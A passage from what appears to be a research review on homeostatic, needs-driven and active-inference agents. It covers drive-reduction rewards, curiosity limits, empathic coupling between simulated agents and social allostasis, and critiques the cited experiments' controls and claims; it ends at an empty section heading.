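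The two rewards can still work together, because a curiosity reward compares an observation with everything the agent has seen in training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode. An agent can therefore try new behavior in each episode to find what makes its observations more predictable. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room, but one that also received a bonus for rarely visited states did reach it. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on the treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where SMiRL already worked well.

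A more direct way to limit curiosity is to make novelty one of the agent's needs. Suppose the set point for novelty is 5, each new sight adds 1 to the level, and the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. At a level of 2, a new sight lowers the drive from 9 to 4, giving a reward of 5. At a level of 6, it raises the drive from 1 to 4, giving a reward of −3, so the agent should go somewhere familiar until the level has fallen. Metoyer's grid-world agents had this kind of need for new views, whereas Tiwari's curiosity signal has a preferred level but does not determine reward.

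Unlike a plain bonus, this arrangement prevents an agent from collecting reward from novelty forever, because the total reward from reducing a drive is limited. However, the designer must also choose a set point for novelty, with little to guide the choice. An animal short of food eventually dies, which limits where the set point for food can sensibly lie, but a shortage of new sights imposes no comparable limit.

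### Needs, prediction error and energy

A recent proposal puts needs and prediction into one learning rule. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, describe the mind as an operating system whose purpose is to satisfy needs, and offer their model as a route to artificial general intelligence. Its reward is:

r = x · (y_before − y_after)

The list y measures how unsatisfied each need is, and the list x gives each need's long-term priority, which the authors call the agent's personality profile. The dot means multiplying each change by its priority and adding up the results. Suppose an action lowers hunger from 6 to 3 but raises danger from 2 to 3. If hunger has a priority of 1 and danger a priority of 2, the reward is 3 − 2 = 1. For a more cautious agent that gives danger a priority of 4, the reward is 3 − 4 = −1.

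This is drive reduction with a weighted sum as the drive, so it is the same as the change in well-being that Salichs and Malfaz called happiness. It also has the weaknesses of a plain sum, since a unit of food is worth the same however hungry the agent is and whatever its other needs are.

Kolonin and Krykov add two new inputs to the reward described above. Their agent learns how useful it is to move from one state to another from that reward, the difference between what it expected and what happened, and the energy its action used. They point out that the reward alone gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Using only the prediction error gives the kind of prediction by which language models learn from text. The full rule would therefore combine self-supervised prediction with a self-generated reward. But they give no formula for combining the three inputs, so the rule does not specify how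 much extra energy use a better prediction justifies.

Kolonin and Krykov's experiment tested only a small part of this. A program learned to play ping-pong against a wall, with four quantities as its needs, none of which was energy. "Happy" recorded the positive feedback for hitting the ball, and "Sad" the negative feedback for missing it. The other two measured how novel the program's states were and how far it had expected them. The researchers plotted all four but varied the priorities of only "Happy" and "Sad". These two are ordinary game rewards, since missing the ball doesn't deplete anything inside the program.

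With equal priorities for hits and misses, the program learned more slowly, and with some boards and delays it never learned the game. When hits had the higher priority, it learned under every condition. The researchers explain that punishment discouraged exploration. Their learning method probably made this worse, because each piece of feedback changed the value of every step since the previous feedback. Suppose the program starts out missing nine times for each hit, and it makes the same move before all ten outcomes. With equal priorities, the move's value is 1 − 9 = −8. If a hit counts ten times as much as a miss, the value is 10 − 9 = 1, and the program will try the move again.

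The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effect of balancing reward and punishment, which Kolonin had already reported, but almost none about needs. The paper also makes the much broader claim that any goal can be described as a combination of basic and lower-order needs. Ping-pong cannot test this claim because the feedback already contained the goal of hitting the ball.

### A classifier that digits can speed up or slow down

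In most homeostatic agents, an unmet need doesn't impair the agent's computation. A grid-world agent that has run out of water still computes its next move as well as before. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object in *Need is All You Need* that variables like this water level are homeostatic only because the designer calls them so. They wanted a network whose own functioning depended on what it perceived.

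The idea goes back to 2019, when Man and Damasio proposed that machines that regulate themselves in a way resembling homeostasis could have something like feelings. These would motivate the machines and help them evaluate their behaviour, and might also help them cope when the world changes. Man and Damasio responded to the worry that such machines would be selfish by arguing that they should have more feelings, so that they could empathise with others. Man and colleagues hold that high-level cognition itself grew out of the ways organisms solved the problem of homeostasis.

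Their network classifies pictures of handwritten digits, which also affect its learning rate (how strongly each example changes the network). Digits 0 to 4 lower the rate, and digits 5 to 9 raise it. The researchers compare the network to someone who must tell coffee from beer while depending on both to regulate their alertness.

The learning rate starts at 0.005 and can change by 0.0005 once every 100 pictures. Suppose the network reads the current picture as a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program trains two simulated versions of the network, one at 0.0055 and the other at 0.005, on the last 100 pictures and their correct labels, then compares how accurately they classify those same pictures. If the version with the higher rate does better, the network accepts the digit and its rate goes up. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the old rate. Ordinary training then continues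 with the correct label for every picture.

To make the world change, Man and colleagues swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of zero and nine, for example, every picture of a 0 has the label "nine" and raises the learning rate instead of lowering it. They varied the number of swaps from 0 to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training pictures). At 500, a swap came every 100 pictures, so the network saw about 20 examples of the two affected digits before the next swap. They repeated each condition 20 times and ran the same tests on pictures of clothing.

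With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating one was slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per epoch. As swaps became more frequent, the constant network's accuracy fell faster. At 500 swaps per epoch, its accuracy was close to the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, gave widely varying results.

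The self-regulating network also raised its learning rate to suit the amount of change, and at 500 swaps the rate levelled off by itself. When calm and stormy periods alternated, the network had the best average accuracy. But it raised its rate in stormy periods and barely lowered it afterwards, which probably explains its relatively poor accuracy in calm ones. The learning rate has no set point to return to, so in this report's terms it is a modulator rather than a need.

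### Vulnerability or ordinary tuning

Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to vulnerability. They argue that a network that misreads a digit will misjudge the digit's effect on itself, so it has a stake in reading correctly. In their published pseudocode, however, the change to the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not on the true label. A network that misreads a 9 as a 4 tests a lower learning rate and, if it accepts the digit, gets exactly that rate, so the error changes only the direction it tries.

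The network does not learn to protect its learning rate either. Its connections change to reduce errors on labelled pictures, as in any classifier. Whether it accepts a digit also depends on the stored labels, so both stages rely on labels supplied from outside. The comparison of the two simulated versions is a signal the network generates itself, but it supplements those labels rather than replacing them.

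The remaining procedure tries a slightly different learning rate and keeps it if accuracy on recent examples improves. This is ordinary tuning, and it unsurprisingly beats a rate that never changes or one that changes blindly. Half of the digits raise the rate and half lower it, so the direction of each trial is close to random.

The obvious control is therefore a second network with the same memory, step size and accuracy check that chooses at random whether to try a higher or a lower rate. If it adapted equally well, the digits' effects would have contributed nothing. A further version should apply the effect of the true label even when the network misreads the digit, so that the danger is real. Better adaptation could be attributed to vulnerability only if this version outperformed the random control.

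The 2022 experiments include neither version. They also omit Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of each update. Man and colleagues argue that such methods accumulate information that is out of date after each change. This is a reasonable objection to Adam, but not to the coin toss or to an even simpler comparison, a constant learning rate fixed at the level where the self-regulating network settled.

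## Agents that act on beliefs about their needs

The simulated animal that collected red and blue balls received an exact reading of each nutrient. A real animal's brain, however, has to infer from noisy signals whether the body is short of water, and a robot's battery gauge can be wrong. In active inference, a theory designed for this situation, agents hold beliefs about their internal state and choose actions that they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty.

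A belief here is a set of probabilities. Suppose a robot is either fed or hungry, considers both equally likely, and has a gauge that is right 80 per cent of the time. One reading of "hungry" raises its probability of being hungry to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If the gauge were right only 60 per cent of the time, two such readings would raise the probability to only about 0.69. The trust an agent places in a signal is called precision, and a more precise signal changes the belief more.

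### Preferences in place of set points

An active inference agent has a distribution of preferred observations instead of a set point, such as 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry". These probabilities represent what the agent wants to observe, not a forecast. As in SMiRL, the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. Under these preferences, "fed" has a surprise of 0.11 and "hungry" a surprise of 2.30.

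The theory behind this, the free energy principle, holds that living things keep their average surprise low. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* that an organism cannot evaluate that average directly, so it instead minimises free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

An agent can remove a mismatch between prediction and observation by changing either one. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, treat the brain's predictions about the body as set points for its reflexes. If the brain predicts 37 °C and the body reports 36 °C, the error triggers shivering until the two match. This works only if the brain keeps predicting 37 °C. If it revised the prediction to 36 °C, the error would disappear and the body would stay cold.

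Allostasis occurs when an agent changes the prediction on purpose. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of an animal that expects to meet an enemy and shifts its hormonal and cardiovascular set points beforehand, so its body is ready to fight or flee. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) extended the scheme to habits and goal-directed behaviour.

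Tschantz and colleagues (2022) simulated reflexive, anticipatory and goal-directed regulation. All three reduced the gap between expected and actual bodily signals, but each needed a different model of how those signals arise. Reflexive regulation needs only a link between present signals and the present state of the body. Anticipatory regulation also needs a link between cues and the deviations that follow them, and goal-directed regulation needs predictions of what the agent's own actions will do. Minimising surprise therefore doesn't produce foresight unless the agent's model predicts future states.

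### Choosing a plan

A goal-directed agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and prefers the plan with the lowest:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the observations a plan should bring are from the preferred ones. For each possible observation, take the logarithm of its predicted probability divided by its preferred probability, multiply by the predicted probability, and add up the results. With preferences of 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry", a plan that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 has a risk of

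0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

A plan that predicts 0.5 and 0.5 has a risk of about 0.51, so on preferences alone the agent chooses the plan with 0.8.

A plan certain to produce the reading "fed" has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which is worse than 0.04. Risk is zero only when the predictions match the preferences exactly, so this agent's ideal plan would produce the reading "hungry" one time in ten. If a greater chance of food should always count as better, the designer must set the preference for "fed" very close to 1. Homeostatic reinforcement learning doesn't have this quirk, because a hungry agent always earns more reward on average from a certain meal than from a chance of the same meal.

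Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain in a reading even if the agent knew its true state, so a noisy gauge makes ambiguity high. Suppose the robot has two plans. The first is certain to feed it, but in a place where its gauge is right only 80 per cent of the time. The robot expects to read "fed" with probability 0.8, and the ambiguity is 0.50. The second plan gives it an even chance of a meal in a place where the gauge is always right, so the ambiguity is zero.

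| Preference for "fed" and "hungry" | G for a certain meal with a noisy gauge | G for an even chance of a meal with a perfect gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | 0.51 + 0 = 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93 | 1.61 + 0 = 1.61 |

With the weaker preferences, ambiguity reverses the choice, and the robot gives up a guaranteed meal to get a clearer reading of its hunger. G can also be written as the expected surprise minus the information the agent expects to gain about its state. A robot that is certain it will be fed learns nothing from its gauge, while one with an even chance of a meal learns a lot from a perfect reading.

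Gambling on a meal could make sense if the robot later used what it learned, for instance to decide whether to keep looking for food. But the formula assigns value to information even if it is useless. The designer also has to choose the strength of the preferences, which determines how much food a piece of information is worth, much as the designer of a drive chooses a scale for each need.

### Sensing the most urgent need

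In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent with limited senses should concentrate them on its most urgent need. Their simulated forager lived on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its food and water levels started at 5 and fell by 1 each step, and it died if either reached zero. A third need, suffocation, grew while the agent stood on water. It wasn't fatal, but it made staying there less attractive. A fourth signal never changed and served as a control.

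In the uniform version, each of the four signals was right 65 per cent of the time. In the attentive version, the agent estimated which need was most urgent, and the signal for that need was right 90 per cent of the time. The other three were right about 57 per cent of the time, so total accuracy across the four signals was the same. An agent survived a trial if it lasted 60 steps.

The attentive agent survived 41.4 per cent of trials and the uniform agent 19.9 per cent, across 11 layouts with 32 runs of 100 trials on each. An agent that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than the uniform one, so treating the signals unequally does not by itself explain the attentive agent's advantage. Even a planner that knew exactly how the environment worked survived only about 66 per cent of trials. On the hardest layouts, the farther resource was six cells from the start and no agent survived,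 presumably because it ran out of food or water on the way.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from planning. The attentive agent lost about half of its advantage when its planner assumed that all four signals were equally accurate, even though its senses were as accurate as before. In the reverse test, where only the planner used the unequal accuracies, the agent survived 86.5 per cent of trials on the five easier layouts, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full version, although the difference could be due to chance.

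The unequal accuracies also act as priority weights. Each signal is right with probability κ and otherwise equally likely to show any of the other five levels, so the effect of a shortfall on the planner's score is proportional to κ − (1 − κ)/5. This factor is 0.88 for the attended need and 0.48 for each of the others, so the planner gives the urgent need about 1.8 times as much weight. A designer could give an agent with perfect senses the same priorities by weighting the needs in its drive. Grimbly and colleagues have not yet compared their agent with one that changes only the weights. They call this comparison the natural next experiment.

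The learning results also leave the role of sharper senses unclear. After the same number of observations, the attentive agent's model of its hunger signal was 63 per cent accurate and the uniform agent's was 30 per cent. The agent that attended to its least urgent need reached 52 per cent, although it had received the least accurate hunger signal of the three.

The experiment does not test the value of information either. According to the supplement, the researchers switched off the reward for information gain in the reported runs, so the forager chose plans only by how well the predicted readings matched its preferences.

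### Affect as confidence in a plan

Active inference agents usually choose among plans with some randomness. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(−γG), where G is the plan's expected free energy (lower is better) and γ is the agent's confidence in its evaluation of the plans. If two plans have G values of 0.04 and 0.51, an agent picks the better one 61 per cent of the time when γ is 1 and 87 per cent of the time when γ is 4.

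Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, proposed that changes in this confidence underlie valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an emotion. They call the signal affective charge. According to *Born to act*, the charge is positive when the agent's prediction errors are shrinking faster than before, and negative when they are shrinking more slowly. A robot that has just found a reliable way to food could therefore have a positive signal while its battery is still nearly empty.

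A reinforcement learner's prediction error can also be positive at that point, but it changes the agent's learned values, whereas γ changes how closely the agent follows its evaluations. Confidence is therefore a modulator in the PSI architecture's sense. It can be misplaced, since a robot with a wrong map may become more confident as it walks away from its charger.

*I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that researchers have tested affective charge in a computer simulation, but that it is unclear what brain mechanism could implement it. In a related account, Van de Cruys treats emotions as continuous feedback on whether uncertainty is rising or falling, and applies this idea to humour, curiosity and the enjoyment of art. Such a signal does not require a bodily variable, so it could in principle accompany work on a crossword as well as a search for food, although the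 agent would still need some reason to prefer a finished crossword.

### An agent with three needs and a claim about feeling

The forager comes from a research group that hopes to build an artificial agent with feelings. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three needs that must work out which to deal with first, taking into account its other needs and the opportunities around it. Similarly, a lecturer with a full bladder usually notices it only when the lecture ends. The agent then adjusts its plan for the chosen need as it learns how well the plan is working, and handles the other needs with fixed routines. The group rejects adding needs together, but its agent still ranks plans by a single number, expected free energy.

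Solms and colleagues report no simulation results in this paper. They refer to a 2025 paper by Hodson and colleagues for an early version of the design. In a master's thesis, Timmer implemented Solms's idea of prioritising needs through precision. The forager tests a simpler form of this idea, in which the agent usually attends to its largest need without considering opportunities.

Solms and colleagues have so far only predicted the behaviour they offer as possible evidence of feeling in their agent. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which meet no nutritional need. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose this kind of test as the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. Solms and colleagues expect their agent to behave similarly if a place still has the signals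 that used to accompany relief but no longer provides relief. The agent would infer that it could meet a need there and keep returning until the need grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

The agent's needs are good or bad only from its own point of view, they differ in kind, and only the most important one guides its flexible behaviour. The agent also has no direct access to its body and must infer the body's state from signals. Solms and colleagues argue that a system with all these features may plausibly feel something.

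They anticipate the objection that a misleading signal has hijacked the agent's reward, so the agent only behaves as if it had feelings. They answer that human addiction could be described the same way, and that we can only infer what others feel. They also concede that a program with no feelings could pass the test if a faulty sensor registered cocaine as nutritious. The comparison with addiction shows that hijacking is compatible with feeling, but not that the agent feels anything. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of saccharin also relies on a misleading signal, and it needs no assumption about feeling.

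Solms and colleagues also argue that an agent without felt uncertainty would notice the missing nutrition and leave at once. But this comparison removes both the feeling and the uncertainty. An agent that felt nothing but estimated its needs from the same noisy signals would be fooled for just as long. Solms and colleagues might deny that such an agent is possible, but that is the point in dispute.

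### The dark room

Active inference faces the same dark-room objection as SMiRL: an organism that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Defenders of active inference reply that an organism measures surprise against its preferences. Suppose the robot with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 expects to read "hungry" 99 per cent of the time after a few hours in the room. Staying then has a risk of about 2.22, while a trip with an even chance of food has a risk of 0.51. The robot leaves the quiet room because it prefers not to be hungry.

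The reply works only if the robot plans far enough ahead. A full robot that plans one hour ahead but needs two hours to reach food will stay where it is until it is too late to get there. The forager had a similar limitation because it planned three moves at a time.

The preferences also have to be suitable. If the designer swaps them, so that the robot prefers "hungry" nine times out of ten, the penalty for staying is about 0.07 and the robot starves in the dark. The robot therefore leaves the room because it prefers being fed, and evolution or a designer has to supply that preference, as with any set point. The theory can explain why a particular animal leaves the room, but it cannot rule out an agent that stays.

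A dark room with a charger is a harder case. A robot whose only need is a charged battery would have no reason to leave except to gain information, and that reason would weaken as less remained to be learned. A designer could add a preference for variety, but would have to decide how strong to make it, as with a need for novelty.

### Compared with homeostatic reinforcement learning

The two approaches can have nearly the same aim. If the preferred readings follow a bell curve around a set point, their surprise is in effect a squared drive, as it was in SMiRL. Minimising G then means minimising the expected drive when the information term is switched off, as in Grimbly and colleagues' runs. The remaining difference is how the agent chooses actions. An active inference agent uses a model to predict the results of its plans, while most homeostatic learners discover by trial and error which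 actions bring reward.

Each method has drawbacks. Grimbly and colleagues gave their agent a fixed model of how its body changes, and the agent had to learn what its signals meant. A homeostatic learner can begin without a model but may need far more experience, as the four-legged animal did. Homeostatic learners could also work without exact readings, because a reinforcement learner with a memory can learn to act on noisy ones.

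So far, homeostatic reinforcement learning has handled larger problems than agents that act on beliefs about their needs, including learning to walk and to survive in Crafter. The forager had five possible actions and compared all 125 three-move plans. With ten-move plans, it would have to compare almost ten million.

Short plans limit what an agent can solve. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), active inference agents had to turn one arrangement into another. On problems that needed four moves, they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time when they planned two moves ahead, about 85 per cent when they planned four ahead, and 100 per cent when they planned five ahead. Nobody has run the two approaches on a shared test of this kind, so the gap in scale may reflect researchers' choice of planning and learning methods more than the theories themselves.

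The puzzles also show that a preferred observation doesn't have to concern the body, since the target arrangement played the same role in the calculation as a reading of "fed". Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy trace the origins of cognition to the regulation of the body in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, which could explain why one mechanism might serve both bodily needs and puzzles. But the puzzle agents received a complete description of what they had to reach, unlike someone working on a proof.

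## Social behaviour from coupled needs

Helping another agent falls between eating and solving a puzzle. Feeding a partner does not raise the helper's own energy, so the goal is outside the helper's body. But the goal still has a variable and a set point, both in the partner's body. Helping is therefore a reasonable first place to test whether bodily needs can produce anything higher than self-maintenance.

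### Observing a need and sharing it

Two brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man simulated this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait for the Possessor to pass it. Each agent's energy level is either high or low. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own level high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's level high. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

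Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One regulated only its own energy. Another did the same but also received the Partner's energy level as an input, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. In the third, which they call affective empathy, the Partner's drive became part of the Possessor's own:

d = d_Possessor + w · d_Partner

The weight w was 0.5. The fourth Possessor had both the input and the coupling.

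In this task an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. The Partner's drive falls by 2.94, and a coupled Possessor counts half of that, or 1.47, so it should pass the food. An uncoupled Possessor counts only the rise in its own drive, so it should eat the food even if it clearly sees that the Partner is starving.

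Over 20 training runs per condition, only the two coupled Possessors learned to sustain both agents for long. The one that could not observe the Partner passed food very often, apparently because it could not tell when the Partner needed any. The one that could observe the Partner passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low.

An uncoupled Possessor let the Partner die even though this also ended the Possessor's own run, probably because a Possessor that keeps eating has a constant drive and so gets no more reward by living longer. A small reward for each step alive would have given a Possessor that could observe the Partner a selfish reason to feed it. None of the four conditions included such a reward, so the finding that observation alone did not lead to feeding covers only agents rewarded solely for changes in drive.

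### Fetching food and rescuing a partner

The second environment was a row of five positions, with the Partner trapped at the left end and food at the right. The Possessor had to fetch the food and pass it to the Partner. Energy now varied continuously around a set point of 0, and the drive was the squared deviation from that point. Each agent lost 0.003 per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, and the run ended if either agent's energy went outside the range from −1 to 1.

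Suppose the Possessor has food, is 0.3 short of energy and is standing beside the Partner. Eating lowers its own drive from 0.09 to 0.04, a gain of 0.05. If the Partner is 0.6 short, passing the food lowers the Partner's drive from 0.36 to 0.25. With w at 0.5, half of that fall counts for the Possessor, a gain of 0.055, so it should pass. If the Partner is only 0.5 short, passing is worth 0.045 and the Possessor should eat. At this value of w, the Possessor helps when the Partner's deficit is roughly twice its own.

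In the third environment, both agents could move freely around a field and collect, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until the other fed it, and occasional accidents dropped an agent to that level. Coupled agents learned to revive an immobile partner by bringing it food, but uncoupled agents did not, even when they could see the partner's energy.

The field result is more surprising than the others because a helper there might later need help itself. Both agents also ran the same network, so a habit of rescuing would have protected each of them. But accidents struck each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the prospect of a future accident has about a twentieth of the weight of an accident now. A learner that counts only its own rewards therefore has only a weak incentive to rescue the other agent.

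### Reading a partner's state

In these experiments the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, whereas animals have to infer each other's state from faces, postures and cries. In their 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the agent's energy level. The Possessor could see the Partner's expression but not its energy level.

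The Possessor had access to its own energy level and expression, so it could use self-supervised learning to train a second network, a decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimated energy in the coupled drive. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

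| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy level, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, and sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, and sees the decoded energy level | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would die after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors did little better than complete neglect. Training the decoder clearly helped the Possessors that had both coupling and an input, but the intervals overlap for those that had coupling alone.

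Even a random, untrained decoder kept the Partner alive for over 1,000 steps. The researchers did not expect this and leave it for further study. A random network may still tend to give larger outputs for larger deviations, in which case reducing its output would usually mean feeding the Partner.

The method assumes that both agents express the same state in the same way, which the researchers guaranteed by giving them identical expression networks. Suppose instead that each agent expresses its energy level as a single number, but the Possessor doubles the level and the Partner does not. A Partner that is 0.6 short shows −0.6, which the Possessor reads as a shortfall of 0.3. The Possessor then estimates the Partner's drive at 0.09 instead of 0.36 and may let the Partner starve. Yoshida and Man justify the assumption for animals of one species, but it is much harder to justify between a robot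 and a person, whose bodies have little in common.

An earlier method, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), made a similar assumption about rewards. Its agent imagines changing places with another and uses its own past experience to evaluate the result. It then averages that value with the value of its own situation, using a selfishness weight set by the designer. The paper acknowledges that many rewards are specific to one agent or task.

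The fixed expression network also makes lying impossible. If the Partner could look hungrier than it was, a coupled Possessor would give it more food than it needed.

### What the coupling amounts to

The reward is the fall in d, so it equals the fall in the Possessor's own drive plus half the fall in the Partner's. A designer would get exactly the same agent by leaving the Possessor's drive unchanged and adding a reward of half a point for each point by which the Partner's drive falls. In this design, therefore, "affective empathy" is mathematically the same as an added reward for helping the Partner.

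Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to separate the two. Sanyal's agent does not learn. It simulates possible actions and scores only its own predicted internal state, which includes distress equal to its own shortfall plus λ times its partner's. With its own energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, the agent eats its food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to the partner when λ is higher. In one comparison, passing the food left the helper with 0.54 energy instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a wrong reading of the partner's energy.

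Sanyal argues that this is more than a relabelled bonus because the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. However, one of the score's four terms is the coupled distress, with a weight of −0.4, so each unit of the partner's distress directly lowers the score by 0.4λ, in addition to its effects on the other terms. The mechanism differs from a separate bonus, but the agent still chooses actions using a score that falls when its partner suffers.

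Sanyal's control condition is also weaker than Yoshida and Man's. With λ at 0, information about the partner cannot affect the agent's decisions. Sanyal acknowledges this and limits the claim to this controller. Yoshida and Man's networks could have learned to use what they observed.

Motivation to help also doesn't guarantee success. In a longer task that involved carrying food along a corridor, the agent rescued its partner at every λ from 0.25 upwards when the task required little energy. When it required a medium or high amount, no value of λ Sanyal tried was enough.

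Coupling can also leave an agent open to exploitation when its partner can act. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents weight their partner's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 and defecting scores 2.5, so two such agents cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1, so the agent keeps cooperating and gets 0 points a round while its partner gets 5.

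In the simulations, strong concern on both sides sustained cooperation, and one-sided concern led to exploitation. Agents that learned to predict their partner but gave no weight to its payoff did not become cooperative. These agents had payoffs instead of bodily needs, so the result extends Yoshida and Man's distinction between seeing and caring to a different kind of agent. But planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that returned each move in kind, so foresight can also matter.

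A homeostatic helper is harder to exhaust because eating becomes more valuable to it as its own shortfall grows, and a partner that has eaten enough no longer adds to the helper's drive. But this protection fails if the partner can fake its need.

### A need for company

Agents can also become social because they need contact. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated groups of six artificial animals that needed energy and contact, with set points that started at 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. Each animal got energy by eating and contact by touching another animal. It pursued whichever need was more urgent, taking into account what was in view.

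Two hormone-like signals adjusted this regulation. The first, modelled on cortisol, rose when needs went unmet and resources looked scarce. Each rise lowered the energy set point by twice as much, within limits, and the set point then slowly drifted back. If the signal rises by 0.05, the set point falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and an animal with an energy level of 0.5 is 0.1 short instead of 0.2. The second signal, modelled on oxytocin, rose in both animals after friendly grooming. It raised the cortisol level at which an animal became stressed and made rank less important in choosing partners. Stressed animals were more likely to attack lower-ranked animals.

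Khan compared animals with fixed set points, animals with the cortisol effect on the set point, and animals with both effects. One world always had four food items. In the other two, the number varied between four and one, gradually or abruptly. Averaged across worlds, animals with the cortisol effect lived about 13 per cent longer than those with fixed set points, and animals with both effects lived about 29 per cent longer. The advantage grew as the food supply became less stable.

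These figures do not show that flexibility was the cause. Khan's animals could lower their energy set point from 0.7 to as little as 0.5, while the comparison animals stayed at 0.7. A group with a fixed set point of 0.6 might also have lived longer, by eating less and leaving more for the others, but Khan did not include one. Changing the set point also carried no penalty in the model, although constant adjustment causes wear in real animals, as Khan acknowledges. Khan also reports that the animals stayed closer to their set points, but this is partly automatic, because lowering a set point reduces the shortfall even if the animal does not eat. The average stress threshold reported for the harshest world is 0.45, but the published formula cannot produce a value below 0.5.

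Nothing in this model makes one animal respond to another's hunger. Grooming helps the recipient, but the groomer does it to meet its own need for contact. Under the formula, any touch raises the contact level, so an attack meets that need just as well as grooming does.

### From vulnerability to care

Some researchers expect care to arise in artificial agents without anyone adding it. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025, revised 2026), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues start from two conditions that they take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that an embodied agent is part of its world, so events can damage its senses, limbs or decision-making. The second is that it drifts towards death unless it works against the drift. They argue that such an agent will have a homeostatic drive, and that it can best serve this drive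 over a long life by keeping control over what happens next.

They measure that control by empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence its future. In a simple world where the result of every action is fully predictable, an agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has none, because all its actions lead to the same state. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore tends to avoid death.

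To explain how self-preservation could lead to care for others, Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that agents gain control by pooling resources and information, so cooperation can benefit them. They also suggest that an agent will reuse its model of its own body to understand others with similar bodies, which could make their interests overlap with its own. Finally, a mortal agent might extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others to persist.

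The paper proposes a research programme and contains no experiments. It cites Yoshida and Man's 2024 work for its second suggestion, but the later experiments count against that suggestion. The uncoupled Possessor with a trained decoder read the Partner's energy through a model of its own body, as the argument describes, and the Partner still died after about 342 steps. Yoshida and Man themselves concluded in 2024 that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

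Cooperation for gain is more plausible, but it lasts only while the agents benefit. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can also increase its empowerment by forcing another to serve it. An agent whose drive covers only its own body gains nothing from what happens after it dies. To strive for anything beyond its death, it would need a drive that already included others, and the argument was supposed to explain how such a drive arises.

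Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, report a basic form of altruism in agents that seek no reward and only try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. In that test, however, the agent's objective also covered the other creature's states, which is another way of building in the connection between them.

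### Where the coupling could come from

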